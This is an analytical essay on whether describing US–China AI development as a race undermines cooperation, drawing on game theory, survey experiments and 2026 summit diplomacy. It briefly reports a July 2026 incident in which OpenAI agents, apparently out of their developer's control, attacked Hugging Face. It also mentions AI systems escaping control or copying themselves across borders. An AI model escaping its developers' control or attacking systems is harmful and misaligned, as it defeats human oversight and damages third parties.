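The Soviet Union had only a modest atomic programme until the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Two weeks later, Stalin created a special committee with sweeping powers to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists tested one in 1949, helped by stolen American designs. In early 1945 it would have been roughly right to say that Moscow was not racing to build a bomb, but that assessment would have been out of date by the autumn.

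An event such as an American AI system plainly speeding up weapons research could change minds in Beijing just as quickly. American talk of a race might also change them. China would start a race with plenty of electricity, a national computing network and companies that can't easily refuse the Party. It would still be short of advanced chips, whereas the only comparable shortage Stalin's scientists faced was of uranium. Qian adds that a Chinese race might differ from the American one, because Beijing could focus on robots that learn from the physical world.

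ChinaTalk suggested that a sudden concentration of resources, together with a change of tone in public statements, would be a sign that China's government is racing to build AGI. Other signs would be that open-weight releases end, leading researchers stop publishing, and the government drops its preference for Huawei and takes whatever Nvidia will sell it.

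## How race framing could prevent cooperation

Some researchers were worried about talk of an AI race a few months after China published its 2017 AI plan. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. A race could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. The narrative is risky even if nobody is racing yet, because people who believe it may start racing.

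Critics argue that race framing makes officials expect the worst of the rival and choose policies to match, such as looser safety rules at home or tighter limits on what the rival can buy. The rival's government concludes from those policies that it faces an opponent bent on winning and responds in kind, which seems to prove the first government right. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of essays from Cambridge that makes the same point. The essayists think the framing is powerful mainly because it can fulfil itself, whether or not it is accurate.

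The 2022 US chip controls show how race framing might reinforce itself and why this is hard to prove. Officials who feared a Chinese lead restricted chip sales to China, China put more effort into making its own chips, and American hawks now cite that effort as a sign of China's determination to win. But China had set up its national chip fund in 2014, so some of what looks like a response to the controls would have happened anyway.

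### Securitisation and the security dilemma

Scholars of international relations use the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. If the audience accepts that the threat is real, a government can do things that ordinary politics would not allow, such as acting in secret or skipping the usual debate.

Securitisation is used to justify exceptional measures, and with AI the measure is often to have fewer rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. He finds this belief in the United States and China, and argues that it reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". His main American example is a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, whose supporters warned that without it the country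 would lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, which shows that securitisation can fail even when China is presented as the threat.

Yoder and Haynes describe the security dilemma as a situation in which states with "mutually-benign intentions" end up in conflict because of misplaced distrust. When one country arms to protect itself, its neighbour can't be sure the purpose is defensive, so it arms too. Both are then less safe, although neither wanted to attack.

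AI is especially likely to cause miscalculation between governments. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI, and that estimates of what AI systems can do are often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each may enter a crisis thinking it would win. Writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao adds in *Beyond the AI Race* that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She thinks race language makes such mistakes more likely because it encourages officials to see even precautions as offensive moves.

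This argument assumes that the distrust is misplaced. If the Chinese state wants to dominate the United States, the two countries' interests conflict, and kinder language would not change that.

### The same choice with two sets of payoffs

A small example shows when framing could matter. Suppose that the United States and China must each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to restrain their AI development or race. These are the payoffs to the United States, and China's are the mirror image:

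| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **US races** | 3 | 1 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but a country that holds back alone gets nothing. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States gets an average of 4*p* by holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, by racing. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is at least 50 percent likely to do the same.

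If American officials put the chance that China will hold back at 60 percent, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so they hold back. If a year of speeches about China's plan to dominate the world lowers their estimate to 40 percent, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so they race, even though China hasn't changed. Chinese officials make the same calculation about the United States, and when they see it racing, they will race as well. Both countries end up with 1 instead of 4, and officials in each can cite the other's racing as evidence that their suspicion was justified.

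If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is always one point more than restraint. Even an American president certain that China would hold back would do better by racing. In this version, framing that changed how much the president trusted China would not change which choice is better.

Game theorists call the first version a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma, and much of the argument between critics and hawks is about which one describes AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank the four outcomes as in a stag hunt. They think racing is so dangerous for everyone, including the winner, that a country would prefer mutual restraint to winning. Someone who expects that whichever country builds superintelligence first will dominate the rest, and thinks that country could control it, will see a prisoner's dilemma.

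Hawks also doubt that China would keep an agreement. NIPP (2026), a think tank that works mainly on nuclear deterrence, argues that Beijing supports AI rules because American courts would enforce them in the United States while Party members would ensure that nobody obeyed them in China. It adds that China is behind, so it would benefit from "slowing everyone else down" while it speeds up. Good inspections could address the first argument, which is about how likely China is to restrain itself. The second is about what China would gain by racing alone, so inspections would help only if they detected cheating early enough to remove that gain.

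AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that the rush by companies and governments to develop AI doesn't show that rushing is in their interest, though many people take it as evidence that it is. The group gives the analogy of people who play chess at a tournament where all the prizes are for checkers. They may play hard, but their strategy is mistaken. Lawfare also argues that the commercial reward for being first may be modest, because AI products have few of the network effects that let the first company into a market keep it.

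Framing may also affect the payoffs people think they face. The idea of a decisive strategic advantage implies that the payoff for racing alone is enormous. If the true figure is 3 and the race narrative has persuaded officials that it is 5, the narrative has done more harm than if it had only made them suspicious, because no reassurance from Beijing could then change their minds. If the true figure is 5, the hawks are right about the situation, and diplomats would have to change the payoffs themselves. Nobody knows the true figure, which depends on how powerful superintelligence would be and whether anyone could control it.

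The political scientist Sarah Kreps rejects both versions. According to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments are likely to miscalculate because nobody knows what the technology can do. If so, faster development could make the world more stable, and mutual restraint would deserve less than a 4. But her argument is about war between states, and faster development would also leave developers less time to learn how to control AGI.

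### What survey experiments have found

The first step of the critics' argument, that framing changes beliefs, is the easiest to test because researchers can show people different messages at random and compare their answers.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (January 2019) reports the most relevant experiment. Some Americans read an article saying the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read one saying an AI arms race could cause a catastrophic war, with a quote from either Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking, who appealed to common humanity. A control group read no article. Everyone then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

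The nationalist message changed very little. Only the Musk version of the warning had a clear effect, cutting agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. This result counts less against the critics than it seems to, because everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had first read that "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one more nationalist paragraph on people who had just read about a race, not the effect of reading about the race itself.

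A later experiment had a cleaner control group, though it wasn't specifically about AI. Yeung and Xu ran it in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and reported it in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* Some participants read a summary of intelligence reports on China's military, subsidies and theft of information. The summary called China the top threat to American technological competitiveness. Those who read it were more supportive of military spending, less trade with China and limits on scientific exchange between the two countries, whether the warning came from Biden, Trump or nonpartisan experts. This result supports the critics, because scientific exchange is one of the main things that cooperation on AI safety would require.

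But the same people did not become significantly more likely to call China a threat. Perhaps most of them already thought so, and the summary only reminded them. If so, warnings about China affect policy by bringing an existing fear to mind, which differs somewhat from the critics' claim that framing creates the fear.

Removing race language might not undo the damage. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran matching experiments in the United States and China in 2020 and 2023. They reminded people of things that should reduce mutual fear, such as trade between the countries, nuclear deterrence, and the possibility that the other side is afraid too. The reminders did not easily reduce people's sense of threat. This suggests that distrust between Americans and Chinese is deep-rooted, and that changing the vocabulary of AI policy would do little to reduce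 it.

Public opinion may not be the main obstacle to cooperation. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of respondents in spring 2025 rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters would choose stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. In an experiment across seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people on average preferred safety to innovation and international to national rules, most clearly for military AI. Many people seem to want both to lead and to be careful. In the GovAI survey, support for military investment was almost unrelated to support for cooperation.

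Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered it important for the United States to be the leader in AI, a party difference that could matter to politicians. But officials, not voters, would negotiate an agreement, and nobody seems to have run such experiments on the officials who make AI policy.

### The attacks on Bernie Sanders's panel

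Race framing may also make it politically damaging to talk to the other side at all. Xiao argues that once people see AI as a contest, a politician who proposes cooperation appears to be giving up an advantage.

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on Capitol Hill about the dangers of advanced AI. Max Tegmark and David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, took part with two Chinese academics, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Criticism began before the discussion started. Responsible Statecraft reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Fox News described the guests as officials linked to China's science ministry who supported Beijing's preferred approach to AI governance. The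 Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* partly supports the critics. Xue said that he and Zeng had served together on the committee that drew up China's AI governance principles, so they weren't simply independent scientists. But little of what they said would have helped Beijing at America's expense. Zeng said that nobody yet knows how to keep superintelligence safe and that nobody should build it until they do, a ban that would also bind Chinese companies. Xue acknowledged the rivalry between the two countries and proposed "safe zones" within it, such as shared safety standards. He called the US–China race an "inaccurate narrative", but then described a global race to build the best safe and reliable model.

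Sanders dismissed the attacks. If Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, he told reporters, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He could say this at little political risk because he is an independent with a safe seat and has spent decades disagreeing with both parties. The risk matters more for a junior member of Congress in a close race, who might see the headlines and decide not to hold such an event. Outsiders would not see that decision, so the Sanders case shows only that contact carries a political risk, not how many meetings that risk has prevented.

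Race framing might affect who talks to China more than whether anyone does. Transformer noted that in the week after Bessent's attack, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, which Bessent would lead. He seems to have objected more to Sanders and his guests than to talking with China. Politicians with a hawkish reputation can often meet a rival without looking weak, as Richard Nixon did when he went to Beijing in 1972. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that joint work by US and Chinese researchers on AI governance intensified while official relations were frozen, and mentions a March 2026 meeting at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for advanced AI.

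### Safety advocates inside China

The main evidence that American race rhetoric also has an effect in China is a complaint Samm Sacks heard at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The complaint was that the AI Action Plan's opening line about "global dominance" had undercut Chinese supporters of safety guardrails.

Race framing could prevent cooperation by weakening advocates of AI safety in both countries. A Chinese official who wants companies to test their models before release has to persuade colleagues who worry that testing will slow China down, and those colleagues can now quote the White House in support. American safety advocates face a similar problem when companies tell Congress that rules would let China take the lead. The word "dominance" probably does more damage than "race", because a country can lose a race and carry on much as before.

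The evidence that American rhetoric has weakened Chinese safety policy is still thin, and the unnamed participant was speaking to an American and had some reason to blame Washington. Chinese safety advocates also kept some influence afterwards. Xue told Sanders's panel that Chinese AI companies signed updated voluntary safety commitments at the 2025 Shanghai conference, and Zeng mentioned recent rules from ten ministries on chatbots that imitate people. However, much of this concerns matters like protecting children, and neither man claimed that China had made its companies slow down. Showing that the rhetoric weakened policy would require something like a draft rule that officials dropped while citing the Action Plan.

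### Language that makes agreement look impossible

Work on the security dilemma makes McInerney's worry about clash-of-civilisations language more precise. In *Racism and security dilemmas* (2023), Johnston argues that the dilemma often comes from false certainty about what the other side wants, whereas most theorists attribute it to uncertainty. Someone who holds a racial stereotype is wrongly certain that another people has a particular character, including hostile intentions.

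In the payoff example, a government that puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 40 percent might raise it to 60 percent after a successful inspection. A government that thinks the Chinese are cheats by nature puts the chance near zero and keeps it there, because it sees any good behaviour as a trick. In December 2020, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote on Twitter that China had "a 5,000 year history of cheating and stealing". Anyone who believed this would expect the supposed cheating to outlast the Communist Party, which has governed China for less than a century, and so would have no reason to negotiate about anything.

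NIPP's prediction that Beijing would cheat is just as pessimistic, but it rests on the Party's power to ignore the law. NIPP makes the same charge against the Soviet Union and Germany after the First World War. A hawk can therefore oppose a treaty without any belief about Chinese character. Critics can challenge NIPP's prediction by examining which agreements China has kept, or by designing better inspections.

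Hostile language about a whole people doesn't always prevent agreements. Kiron Skinner of the State Department described China as a non-Caucasian competitor in April 2019, and the United States and China signed a trade deal nine months later. Trade deals are easier than AI agreements because each side can check whether the other is complying, for example by tracking soybean purchases. Beliefs about the other side's character should matter most where cheating is hard to detect, which may well include AI.

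### The reply from strength

Some people who want cooperation also want hawkish policies, because they think China will negotiate seriously only under pressure. Brendan Steinhauser heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that tries to persuade conservatives to care about AI safety. In Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), he says that the government must talk to China about AI "from a position of strength" and that the Communist Party is obviously an adversary.

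The Cold War offers a good precedent for combining competition with cooperation. In 1979 NATO decided to put new American nuclear missiles in Europe to counter Soviet ones, while offering to negotiate over both. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived in 1983. They returned in 1985, and in 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated the whole class of missiles. Without the American missiles, Moscow would have had little reason to give up its own. But the years in between were dangerous, and Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was unusually willing to make concessions, while China has no obvious counterpart to him.

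Pressure can also encourage cooperation in the payoff example. If chip controls mean that China would gain little by racing alone, they may turn a situation in which racing is always the better choice into one in which the choice depends on trust. This answers the prisoner's dilemma better than anything the critics of race framing offer, because softer rhetoric would not change the payoffs.

However, pressure brings a rival to an agreement only if the rival believes the pressure will ease once it agrees. A government that announces it wants global dominance makes this hard to believe. Reagan seems to have understood this. He called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, but in January 1984, while keeping the missiles in place, he gave a conciliatory speech about the two countries' common interest in avoiding war.

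Strength may also make a country more fearful. *The Damocles Delusion* uses experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and the texts of American Cold War officials to argue that people who feel powerful exaggerate threats because they rely more on gut feeling. If so, an American government with a large lead might be less willing to make a deal than one with a small lead. NIPP's reasoning also discourages a deal. NIPP takes Beijing's interest in AI rules as a sign that China is behind and wants to slow others down, but if China were ahead, hawks would presumably say that it had no reason to agree. Hawks who want strength to lead to an agreement have to say what Chinese behaviour they would count as a sincere offer.

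Careless rhetoric can undermine even a hawk's own policy. Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology may have lost Nvidia sales that the administration wanted, though Beijing might have rejected the chips anyway to protect its own chipmakers.

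## What US–China talks on AI safety show

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI safety several times since 2023, even as the race rhetoric continued. The record of these talks can help test critics' claim that such rhetoric reduces cooperation.

Much safety work doesn't need a foreign partner. An American company can test its own models, guard them against theft and delay a release without Beijing's agreement. But a country's own precautions would not be enough if an AI system escaped its developers' control in the other country and copied itself across the border, or if terrorists used the other country's model to design a virus. Each government also wants to be sure that the other's AI systems won't start a war by mistake. A limit on how powerful AI may become is the most demanding goal, because if one country stops alone, its rival can continue.

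### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four dangers of cooperating with a rival. Joint safety research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in jointly built software. The first danger is real because some safety techniques also improve performance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers people prefer, makes models better behaved but also much more useful.

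Bucknall and colleagues judged four areas of research against these dangers. Two seemed particularly suitable: ways to verify that a country is keeping an agreement about AI, and shared procedures for handling AI safely. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon are riskier to share, because designing the tests requires some of the knowledge that governments keep secret.

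Both kinds of caution have Cold War precedents. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped the two governments agree on how to check limits on testing. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The locks made an accidental war less likely, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about American bombs.

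The paper's conclusions are expert judgements, and the paper doesn't measure the benefits of cooperation. It gives good reasons to think some joint work would be fairly safe, but not to think this work would achieve much.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, examined whether the two countries share the same concerns about AI. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents. Researchers fluent in both languages read these line by line and marked each passage about a risk or a way of governing AI. They graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak, and found it at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy. Both countries were concerned, for example, about whether AI systems are reliable and whether users know enough about how they work.

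The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. This makes the overlap more convincing, since neither government wrote these documents to please foreigners. But the grades depended on the researchers' judgement, and they did not formally measure how often they agreed with one another. Two governments can also both want reliable chatbots while disagreeing completely about superintelligence. Many of the American passages came from a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Soon afterwards, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

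Saad Siddiqui helped lead both papers and works for the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Both papers come from people who already favoured cooperation, though that doesn't make the papers wrong.

### The first agreements

In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England, acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms this was "coordination", in which countries state a common goal and pursue it separately, rather than "collaboration", in which they act together. Six months later, at the next summit in Seoul, China did not join the governments' statement, although the Chinese developer Zhipu signed safety pledges for companies.

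The first official talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and lasted a day. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They planned further rounds, but more than two years passed before the next one.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was the most specific result of this period. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed not to integrate AI into nuclear command systems, but the White House's account of the meeting includes no such agreement, only a need for prudence in developing military AI. The difference matters because a president could keep control over the decision to launch and still rely on an AI system that wrongly reported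 an incoming attack.

Scientists have been much more specific than governments about limits on AI. The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, researchers called for coordinated global action. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. Researchers can agree on such limits more easily than governments can, because researchers don't have to enforce them.

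Ordinary research collaboration between the two countries has also continued. Bucknall and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. However, most American safety papers have no foreign authors. The complete data end in 2022, before race rhetoric peaked and long before Chinese scientists boycotted a leading AI conference over its sanctions rule.

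### Beijing and Washington, 2026

On his way home from Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed working together on guardrails for AI. Asked which guardrails, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman went further and said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found that they meant different things by "stability", which she called "a mutually useful ambiguity".

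In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the September talks would be the first on AI between the two countries under Trump. Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington that month. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

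On the morning of the 24 September summit, Trump seemed to rule out anything more. He wrote on social media that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his name for AI, "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also", as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports. Xi contradicted him, at least in tone, when he spoke the same day of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

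The agreement appeared late the next night in a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced three things about AI:

- The governments set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would hold the next exchange by November.
- They would create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.
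- Both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

The third promise was broken eight weeks later, at least in translation, when Xinhua's English report on the leaders' next meeting used the term "artificial intelligence".

The channel is the most practical of the three, and Chinese officials confirmed it too. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. But the fact sheet doesn't define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

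The problem is illustrated by the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a platform where developers in both countries share their models. Chinese companies would have wanted to know quickly whether anyone had tampered with their files. But an American official might have considered the attack a crime against a private company, not a threat to national security, and concluded that there was no duty to call Beijing. Calling would also have meant admitting that a leading American developer had lost control of its agents, and perhaps revealing what those agents could do. A Chinese official would have the same reasons to keep quiet about an AI accident in Hangzhou.

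A communication channel can become useful even if its uses are not defined at first. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wanted to keep the new dialogue limited. Stan quotes him as writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

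### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he said it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. His plan fits Bucknall and colleagues' advice if officials share procedures, such as how long to test a model and who should sign off on the results. It would be harder to justify sharing the questions used to test a model's knowledge of weapons.

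Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. Chinese companies had been getting around them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, so the chips never entered China. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

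The meeting went ahead anyway. The accounts of what the leaders agreed about AI differ a good deal:

| Account | What the leaders agreed or said |
|---|---|
| Trump on NBC, 19 November | It would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" |
| Trump on Fox News, 19 November | Both support safety regulation and will work on reasonable rules |
| Xinhua, 19 November | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI |
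| Bessent on CNBC, 20 November | People must be involved in military decisions that use AI |

Nobody has specified what the "minimum guardrails" are. When asked about the term, Trump said that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulations that would control or suppress AI, adding, "Frankly, I won't allow that." News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), which relays his Fox interview, notes that the Chinese embassy's account contains no specific new rules either.

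Bessent's military pledge would be the most important result if it is firm, but he described it in two ways. AsiaOne quotes him as saying both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would apply to a ship's defences that shoot down missiles faster than a sailor could react. The second might only require a general to approve an operation, after which AI could choose the targets. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither version, only Xi's general remark about human control. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

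As of 6 December, Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's report on the issues left for that meeting mentions tariff cuts and the trade truce but not AI. The summit is also an unpromising place to agree on broader AI rules. The United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and sources cited in Patrick (2026), *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, said in July that Washington had thinned out the summit's agenda.

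### Doubts about Beijing's sincerity

Many American specialists suspect that Beijing wants talks for reasons largely unrelated to safety. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that China hoped to gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. If so, it succeeded only in part. The two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to keep their trade truce, according to BigGo Finance, but Washington had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. A guest on a PBS panel in May said that Beijing was trying to lock the United States into guardrails that would give China a veto over American security decisions. She was talking about the whole relationship, but the worry also applies to AI, since China could present a new chip rule as a breach of the spirit of cooperation.

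Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of the Americans. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it was afraid of losing, and would tighten its controls whatever happened. Washington did tighten its controls. Hawks in each country have taken the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. But one Chinese assessment of the May summit, published by Fudan University (2026), called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

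Xi has called for human control of AI at both autumn summits, but he gives up nothing by saying so. He may fear losing control of superintelligence, or he may only be expressing the Party's usual wish to control anything powerful. China's behaviour in past crises is a better reason for doubt. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing refused. Chinese officials might also leave the AI channel unanswered when it was most needed.

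Sincerity matters more for some agreements than for others. If China learned how American companies test their models and then did nothing with it, the United States would lose very little. A false assurance over the incident channel could do more harm, because American officials might relax when they should be disconnecting computers. The military pledge depends most on trust, because nobody can tell from outside a weapon whether its software waits for a human decision. This is one reason Bucknall and colleagues included verification in the two areas they favoured. Neither government has announced any joint work on verification.

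The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), its sceptical account of the Beijing summit, that future engagement will be about "testing commitments". Its brief before the Washington summit likewise proposed using the meeting as a "maintenance check" on whether China had done what it promised in May (Heritage Foundation, 2026). This is sensible advice, but officials can only apply it to commitments specific enough to break. China would break a commitment to buy soybeans if it bought too few, but it is hard to see how either country could violate an agreement to exchange views.

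### Whether race talk has cost anything

The events of 2026 refute the strong version of the charge of lost cooperation, which is that governments that describe AI as a race can't cooperate on its dangers. Trump told the United Nations that America had to win the contest with China, and three days later he agreed to a dialogue with Xi. The chip rule didn't stop the Shenzhen meeting either. Biden's officials had also combined chip controls with the Geneva talks and the statement on nuclear weapons.

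But the events of 2026 tested the race narrative more than they tested hostility to China. Brookings points out that Trump has consistently shown respect for Xi in public, spoken of the two countries as a "G2", and loosened some earlier limits on chip sales. It also describes his administration as treating China as a different civilisation with its own customs. McInerney feared that people who think in terms of civilisations would see no point in negotiating, but Trump evidently sees one. The year's events don't show whether a president who combined race talk with denunciations of the Communist Party would have got any agreement.

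A more modest charge is that race talk makes agreements thinner, later or more fragile. The evidence is strongest for thinner agreements. The Straits Times reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. This is direct evidence of the effect critics describe. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps similarly said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value each places on AI for global competition "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

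Even so, fear of China is not the only explanation. Kratsios objected to any international control of AI, and the administration dislikes most AI regulation at home, so it might have refused anything stronger even in talks with an ally such as Canada. Kreps's point also concerns actual competition between the two countries, which would continue even if politicians stopped calling it a race.

The 28-month gap between the Geneva talks and the next official talks is harder to blame on race talk. In that time the United States changed presidents and the two countries fought a trade war, with tariffs above 100 percent at one point. Trump was no less keen on winning in September 2026 than in 2025, but AI systems had become much more capable, and some had caused serious incidents. In the weeks before the Washington summit, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic and Altman said that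 OpenAI was also scaling back its development, according to ABC News. Governments may simply have begun to talk when they became frightened enough.

Disputes over Taiwan caused the best-known breakdowns in US–China security talks. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, and suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. The AI dialogue has so far survived a new chip rule, though analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the rule would test a fragile détente. If the dialogue collapses, Taiwan is at least as likely to be the cause as anything American politicians say about winning at AI.

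Nobody can observe how the same two governments would have acted in the same year without the race narrative, and the available comparisons are all imperfect. American and British government institutes have tested AI models together, which is far more than the United States and China have attempted, but allies have many reasons to trust each other. Other areas of US–China cooperation offer a closer comparison. According to Xinhua's account of Shenzhen, joint work against drug trafficking and online fraud and on returning illegal immigrants has already produced results. Critics would predict this contrast with AI, since hardly anyone describes those subjects as a race. But the contrast may also reflect other differences, since drug enforcement gives neither country a military advantage and police can measure results by counting seizures.

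Records of the negotiations would be more informative than another summit. If they showed that American officials drafted a definition of an incident and then dropped it because it might help China catch up, critics would have strong evidence that race thinking weakened the agreement. If they showed that Chinese officials refused the definition to protect their own secrets, American rhetoric would have had little to do with the agreement's weakness.
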